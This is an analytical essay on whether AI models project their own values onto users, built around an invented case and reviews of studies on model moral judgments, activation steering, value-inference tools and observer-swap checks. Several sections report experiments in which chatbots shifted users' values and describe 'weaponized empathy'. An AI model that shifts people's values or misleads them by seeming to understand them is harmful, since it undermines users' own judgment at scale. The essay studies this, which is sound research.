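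The models ranked the kinds of wrong in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. For almost every company, the more capable models were further from the human averages. Kirgis doesn't claim to know the cause, but one possibility he raises is that the loyalty scenes often set loyalty against honesty, which developers try to train into their models.

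Kirgis's results warrant some caution because the study used a single human sample, Americans may have changed their minds since 2015, and models are sensitive to the wording of questions. The newest models in the study are from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which is now old, but they include Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that answered the questionnaire for Yun and colleagues. A more recent study, *Model vs. User* (2026), used Schwartz's categories and found that the models it tested leaned toward self-direction and universalism (tolerance, justice and the protection of nature).

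The model underestimated how much people value tradition, and there is evidence that models, including this one, give less weight to authority and loyalty than people do. These findings don't by themselves show that the model read its own values into its users, because a model that treats disobeying one's father as a minor offence could still report correctly that Ruth thinks it a serious one.

### Other explanations for the same error

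The conversations alone could have produced this pattern. Day asked people about their lives, and people answer such questions by describing decisions, which look like self-direction. Few are likely to mention keeping a religious holiday unless it falls that week. When Yun and colleagues sorted the conversation topics into six areas of life, only 6.3% came under culture. Gemini had to score every statement, even those the chats didn't cover, and in P6's case it treated the lack of evidence as a reason for a low score. Any system that did this regularly would underestimate how much people value tradition, whatever its own values.

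Two participants' answers about nature help separate this explanation from projection. P14 rated caring for nature at 6 and P9 at 5, but Gemini gave both of them a 2. If it had filled the gaps in their conversations with values like those in *Model vs. User*, it should have given high scores, since protecting nature belongs to universalism. It seems to have based the scores on what they talked about. P14 had expected it to infer his concern for nature from his interest in meditation. P9 thought her low score was partly fair, because she cares about nature but does little for it. However, the paper also includes one participant's chart in which Gemini overestimated concern for equality and justice, as projection would predict. These are only a few cases, but the scores don't all lean toward the model's own values.

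Exaggeration is another possible explanation. Suppose a participant gives self-direction a 5 and tradition a 3. A system that correctly infers which she values more, but tends to give extreme answers, might give 6 and 2. It would then overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition without favouring either. Participants complained about this. One agreed with the direction of an answer but said that "6 is not the number I'd give." Another, P5, thought that Koreans like herself tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she might answer more like the AI if she took the questionnaire again. If exaggeration is the cause, the errors should reverse for people who value tradition most. We can't check this with a sample of students and young professionals.

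A system might know that young English speakers who chat with bots are, on average, not very traditional, and assume this of everyone in the study. It would then be wrong about those from more traditional homes, but because it relied too much on an average, not because it read its own values into them. The participants' own answers were imperfect too. P2 and P17 realised afterwards that they had misread some of the statements, and P16 hesitated over "secure and stable" because she thought it might make her sound like a Republican.

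Yun and colleagues suggest that the bias toward independence probably comes from the models' training data. They didn't test this, and even if it is true, it wouldn't show whether the models project their own values onto users. Training data could lead a model to prefer independence and attribute that preference to users, or to believe falsely that most people prefer independence. Both models would make the same mistake about Ruth, but only the second would correct it after learning how people like Ruth feel.

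Another part of the study provides better evidence that inferences from chat can reflect the user. A faster Gemini model answered, on each participant's behalf, whether a thriving society needs strong community bonds more than individual freedom. Participants then rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing its source. Answers based on their chats scored 4.95 out of 6, compared with 3.35 for answers based on random values. In one published example, the model chose community over freedom, and the participant gave its answer the top score. The ratings mix opinion with style, so they can't show exactly how well the model understood participants' values, but they make it unlikely that it gave everyone the same independent-minded self.

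### A model is not one of its users

Ruth's friend can treat her own values as some evidence of Ruth's, because both women belong to the same population. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, because its values aren't a random sample of its users' values. They come from a mixture of other people's writing and its developers' decisions, and Kirgis's results suggest that they differ from most people's in a consistent direction. A model's preference for independence therefore shouldn't affect its estimate of what Ruth prefers, unless its developers deliberately matched its values to those of people like her.

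There is also less justification for a model to project its own values onto users, because it has learned from the writing of many people and doesn't have to rely on a single case.

A widely used model also advises a very large number of people, and if it projects, it will push all of them the same way. If Ruth's friend and aunt both project, by contrast, their mistakes at least push her in opposite directions. Consulting a model from another company might not provide much balance. Kirgis found consistent differences between companies, but most of the models leaned the same way compared with people.

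### How to test for projection directly

A direct test requires changing a model's values and then checking whether its picture of a user changes too. None of these studies did this. Researchers can come close to assigning values to a model, which they couldn't do with the people in the earlier experiments.

Yu and colleagues have developed one way to do it. They average a model's internal activity while it processes short scenes about a value such as loyalty, then subtract the average for other scenes. This gives a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to loyalty. When they add a multiple of this direction while the model is running, its moral judgments shift predictably. Researchers could use this to make two versions of one model, one that leans toward family duty and one that leans toward independence, and give both the same information about Ruth.

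The stories would need two sides that people recognise as duty and independence. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models learn people's values or only their superficial preferences, checked whether people could recognise the values in its options. It told them which of two values a user preferred and asked which of two options that user would choose. They picked the option that matched the value in 182 of 200 trials.

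The stories should then vary three things separately: which side the model favours, which side the user ranks first, and which side most people in her position favour after long interviews. Each story would state the interview results so that the model doesn't have to guess them. In each case in the table, only one rule would lead a model to say that independence is Ruth's deeper value.

| The model leans toward | Ruth ranks first | Most people like Ruth favour | The model says "independence" only if it follows |
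|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Duty | Duty | Its own values |
| Duty | Independence | Duty | Her stated ranking |
| Duty | Duty | Independence | The average |

Researchers should also reverse every case, so that a model can't appear to follow one of these rules just by always answering "independence". And they should swap Ruth's belief and her feeling in half the stories, in case a model always sides with feelings.

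Asking the model for a probability as well as a verdict would help here, as in the experiment proposed for liberals and conservatives. Suppose the version that leans toward duty gives a 40% chance that Ruth would choose architecture after long reflection, and the version that leans toward independence gives 60%. The facts about Ruth are the same in both cases, so none of the 20-point gap is justified.

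The main weakness of this design is that steering a model toward independence might also make it more likely to mention independence in any context, including when it describes Ruth. To check for this, researchers could ask each version factual questions, such as what Ruth said came first and what most people like her concluded. If the version steered toward independence gets these wrong, the steering has damaged its understanding of the story, and its judgment of Ruth is weak evidence about projection.

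Steering may also wear off. *Model vs. User* reports that the effects of steering often faded or reversed over a conversation, although some methods held up against pressure from the user. Researchers would therefore need to measure a model's values again when it describes Ruth.

Yu and colleagues' method works only on models whose internal activity researchers can access and change, so people outside the companies that make them can't use it on most commercial assistants. They could instead give the same conversations to models from different companies and check whether the models that give the least weight to loyalty also attribute the least loyalty to users. This would be easier, but it has the same flaw as comparing liberals with conservatives, because the models also differ in many other ways.

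Invented characters like Ruth are easy to control, but evidence from real users would be more convincing. Researchers would need to record how each person ranks her own values before she talks to any model, because *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that such conversations can temporarily shift people's priorities. They should also vary how firmly users state their rankings. A model might accept Ruth's word when she insists that her parents come first but rely on its own values when she hesitates or says nothing. In the study by Yun and colleagues, Gemini's only evidence was casual chats, and most people who ask a chatbot for advice probably don't begin by ranking their values either.

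## Whether a person's agreement shows that the attribution is right

Suppose a friend or a chatbot tells Ruth that deep down she wants to build things, and Ruth thinks for a moment and says "You're right". Endorsement, a person's agreement that an attributed value is really theirs, is the natural defence of any claim about a deeper commitment against the charge of projection. Ruth presumably knows more than anyone else about what she values. But she answered only after hearing the claim, which may have influenced her answer.

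### What agreement can mean

Ruth may have recognised a value she already held. Perhaps she has sketched houses since she was twelve but never thought about what this meant to her. In that case, the friend was right before Ruth agreed.

Ruth may instead have adopted the value during the conversation because she found her friend's description of her attractive. In that case, she does now put the career first. People often get values from their friends, and there need be nothing wrong with that. But the friend had said that Ruth was mistaken by standards she already held, which was false at the time.

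Or Ruth may agree only because she doesn't want to argue or because her friend sounds so sure. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Krosnick's description of a similar tendency in surveys, where people endorse any assertion in a question, and his estimate that the effect is around 10%. This may be because people don't like to contradict the authority they assume is behind a questionnaire. They might defer even more to a fluent chatbot that seems to know a great deal, though this is a guess.

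Ruth's agreement is still evidence, but its strength depends on how often she would agree with a false claim. In the earlier calculation, a friend who had heard Ruth put obedience first should have thought there was a 1/3 chance that independence was her deeper value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ruth would say "You're right" 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Her agreement then raises the probability only from 33% to 43%. If she would accept a false claim only 10% of the time, her agreement raises it to 82%.

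### Telling recognition from adoption and deference

Three kinds of evidence can help to show what Ruth's agreement means.

| Ruth's agreement is | What she said and did beforehand | What she tells someone else weeks later | Her answer to the opposite claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Fits the claim | The same | No |
| Adoption | Need not fit the claim | Probably the same | Perhaps yes, if someone had argued for it as well |
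| Deference | Need not fit the claim | Her old view | Yes, if the speaker seemed equally sure |

Earlier statements and choices are the best way to tell whether a person has recognized a value they already held or adopted a new one. It helps if someone recorded them at the time, because once Ruth has agreed, she may remember the sketches and forget the years when she didn't draw. A missing record proves little, since people can hold a value for years without mentioning it.

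Asking Ruth again after a delay helps to identify deference, especially if the second person to ask doesn't know what her friend said. But it can't show whether she recognized a value she already held or adopted a new one, because a new value may last as long as an old one.

A person who has accepted one claim about her deeper value would have to contradict herself to accept the opposite claim, so it is hard to test both on the same person. Researchers could instead tell a random half of a group that independence is their deeper value and the other half that duty is. If 80% of each half agreed, at least 60% of the whole group would have accepted whichever claim they heard, and their agreement would be no evidence of which value was deeper.

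Yun and colleagues report that 13 of their 20 participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. But a participant who doubted his own answer after reading Gemini's explanation might have found an explanation for the opposite answer just as convincing. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system misleads people by appearing to understand them.

### Chatbots that changed people's values

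Adoption is a bigger worry if a conversation can change what people value. Three preregistered experiments, reported in two papers, suggest that it can, at least as measured by questionnaires.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, 200 US adults read three real requests for advice. After each one, they wrote their advice and rated 19 statements about their own values. One request came from an eighteen-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer but whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. Before writing about the second request, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend an action or advocate for any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third request.

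The researchers measured how much more weight people gave to personal values, such as independence and achievement, than to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with people who read the summary, those who talked to a chatbot shifted toward personal values by 0.43 points on a six-point scale with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations). The shifts came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, and participants didn't report caring much less about others.

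After the third request, in the same session, the groups no longer differed reliably. The chatbot users' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, but about a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group, whose scores had risen by 0.11. The chatbot users also spent several minutes longer on the second request, so extra time to think may explain some of their shift.

If asked right after the chat, more of these participants might have said that achievement was one of their deepest values than an hour earlier. How highly they rated the chatbot didn't reliably predict how far they had shifted, so their ratings would have been little help in detecting the change. The researchers recommend measuring people's values before the conversation, measuring them independently of the chatbot, or asking again after a delay.

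In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules (deontology) and one that argued from the best overall outcome (utilitarianism). Participants judged whether it was acceptable to cause harm in 20 dilemmas. The harm led to a greater good in only half of them.

The standard method for scoring such answers estimates utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. If someone rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 dilemmas where it does little good and in 4 of the 10 where it does a lot of good, her utilitarian score is the difference, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Her deontological score is the 0.4 divided by one minus her utilitarian score, or 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

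The first experiment had 124 participants, who judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The table shows the gap between the two chatbots' groups in standard deviations.

| Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
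| Utilitarian | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments and were not just complying. The delay makes politeness a less likely explanation, since no chatbot was present at the end. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their verdicts and stuck to them. The researchers call the decay slight, although the deontological gap shrank by about two fifths.

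The experiment also comes close to testing the opposite claim, because it assigned people to the chatbots at random. The groups started out alike, so many of the people who moved toward rules would probably have moved toward outcomes if they had talked to the other chatbot. Their new answers lasted, but this doesn't show that they had held one principle more deeply all along. They may have already accepted both to some degree, and the chatbot may have strengthened one.

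A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that used no chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations and the outcome-based one raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Participants also rated 11 policies, on subjects such as vaccination and gun ownership, which the chatbots had not been asked to discuss. A mediation analysis linked the rise in deontological scores to less willingness to vote for any of the policies. As with the earlier research on true selves, this kind of analysis can't establish that one judgment caused the other.

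We can't tell from these two papers why one shift faded within a session and the other lasted for two weeks. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued for a principle through twenty cases, which may explain the difference. But the two studies also used different measures, and only Lyu and colleagues' participants saw the same dilemmas again. None of the chatbots was meant to tell people what they valued deep down. The experiments therefore show that people can adopt values from a chatbot, but not how often people agree with a claim about themselves for that reason.

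### Showing people the evidence

If Ruth could see the evidence for a claim about her, she could check more than how plausible it sounded. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, built a program that reads someone's messages to different people and rates how strongly each conversation expresses ten of Schwartz's values. Users can open a conversation behind a score and read the messages and the model's one-sentence reason for each rating. The model can also record that a conversation contains no evidence about a value, an option Gemini lacked when it answered the questionnaire in Yun and colleagues' study.

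Eighteen people, most of them young and university-educated, provided 79 chat histories. Before seeing any results, they said whether they showed more of a particular value to one person than to another. When they chose one of the two, the program's inference matched their answer 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The questions covered the largest differences the program had found for each person, so this result is weak evidence about smaller ones.

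Seeing the evidence helped some participants reject an inference. The program had interpreted one man's effort to finish a task as concern for his group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". Another man saw that his low score for universalism in a conversation with his mother was based on a joke.

Other people changed their minds after seeing the evidence. Some of one participant's results were the opposite of his earlier answers. After reading the conversations and the model's reasons, he said he couldn't dispute the logic and hadn't been thinking about all those conversations. He may well have recognised something true about himself, and we know he changed his mind only because he had answered beforehand. But he read the messages together with the model's interpretation of them. A better test would show some people the messages alone and others the same messages with reasons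 for the opposite rating.

The system's values could affect both how the model interprets a conversation and how insightful it rates that conversation. A conversation rated most insightful counts up to five times as much as one rated least insightful. Koo and colleagues chose this weighting because people in early trials found that the resulting profiles better fitted their own view of their relationships. So they used people's agreement to build the program as well as to test it.

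The choice of categories matters too, because some values come up in messages much more than others. The model found evidence about self-direction in over 94% of conversations but about tradition in only 18%. It didn't give a value a low score just because evidence was missing, but a user who looked through the evidence would see far more about self-direction than about tradition. Ruth might mistake this imbalance for a fact about her priorities.

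Koo and colleagues don't claim that any of a person's profiles is more authentic than the others. Ruth might sound independent when writing to her friend and dutiful when writing to her mother. Both profiles could be accurate, but neither would show which value has more authority for her.

### Asking people to state their own values

A system could rely less on interpretation by asking people what they value. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. GPT-4 asked each participant what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. When people answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask about choices they had made, or what someone they admired would pay attention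 to. It then drafted a short description of the value, called a values card, which participants could edit until they were satisfied.

In the study, 97% of participants ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. This method gives a person more control than reading her messages does, because she can remove a sentence she disagrees with. But GPT-4 still chose the follow-up questions and wrote the first draft, and people may accept a well-written draft that they wouldn't have written themselves.

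The researchers' definition of a value also limits what a card can contain. It excludes rules and political slogans, so someone who begins with "abortion is murder" must end up with a card that says something else. People whose first answers sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. This is encouraging, but feeling well represented is also a form of agreement, and the researchers asked about it straight after the process, when it is hardest to rule out that people had adopted the value on the card or were deferring.

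GPT-4 wrote stories in which an invented person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser, rather than ranking their own values. The researchers then combined the answers using PageRank, a method for ranking items by the links between them, to find which values people considered wisest in each situation. This produces a ranking for a population and doesn't show which of Ruth's values is deeper for her.

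The stories are also where the model's values could most easily enter. Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by having the model write every story in both directions. If as many participants thought someone wiser for moving from duty to independence as for moving from independence to duty, their judgments would depend mostly on the writing.

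A simpler procedure might work better for advising one person. Before the system offered any interpretation, Ruth could describe a few occasions when she had to choose between her family and her own work, and say which mattered more each time and why. The system's values could still influence which occasions it asked about and how it summarised her answers, but Ruth could compare the summary with her own words.

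### Swapping the observer

Another way to test a claim about Ruth is an observer-swap check, in which judges with opposed values separately assess the same material about her. Only the inferences they share count as evidence about Ruth. Someone should measure the judges' values beforehand, because otherwise critics could choose "opponents" who were likely to agree with them.

The friend and the aunt would make a suitable pair, since they read the same facts in opposite ways. As an invented example, suppose they gave these probabilities.

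| Claim about Ruth | Friend | Aunt | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She means it when she says her parents come first | 85% | 95% | Probably true |
| She would regret never studying architecture | 90% | 70% | Probably true |
| Independence is her deeper value | 75% | 20% | Nothing either way |

The aunt's 70% is especially informative because she wants Ruth to stay at home and would prefer to believe Ruth would have no regrets. The friend's 85% is informative for the same reason. They could tell Ruth both things with some confidence, but they would have to leave the question about depth to her.

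A true claim will sometimes fail the check, because one stubborn judge can block any claim. A claim that fails is therefore unsupported, but not necessarily false. If the friend knows about earlier choices that the aunt has never heard of, she can describe them and ask the aunt to judge again.

An observer swap needs AI models with opposed values, and using several models doesn't guarantee that. Koo and colleagues had 12 models rate four of the researchers' own chat histories. The models' ratings of single conversations differed by an average of 0.84 points on a five-point scale. Their overall rankings of the ten values were much closer, with an average correlation of .81. This suggests that the profiles don't depend much on the choice of model, but the researchers hadn't selected models with opposed values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, chatbots from three companies moved people's values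 in nearly the same direction, so replacing one with another could leave a shared preference in place. A better swap would use two versions of one model, one steered toward duty and the other toward independence.

Even judges with opposed values can share a bias. If two judges each get 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong for unrelated reasons, they will both be wrong on only 9% of the questions. If their mistakes have the same cause, they could both be wrong on as many as 30%, and the second judge's agreement would then add no evidence that the first is right.

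Omar's story shows how this could happen. Liberals and conservatives would probably agree that his new respect for minorities reflects his true self, although nothing in the story supports this. Their inference would pass the check because both groups approve of the change. Ruth's friend and aunt may both assume that one of her two values must be deeper. If Ruth has never settled which comes first, they are both wrong, and swapping the friend for the aunt would not reveal the mistake.
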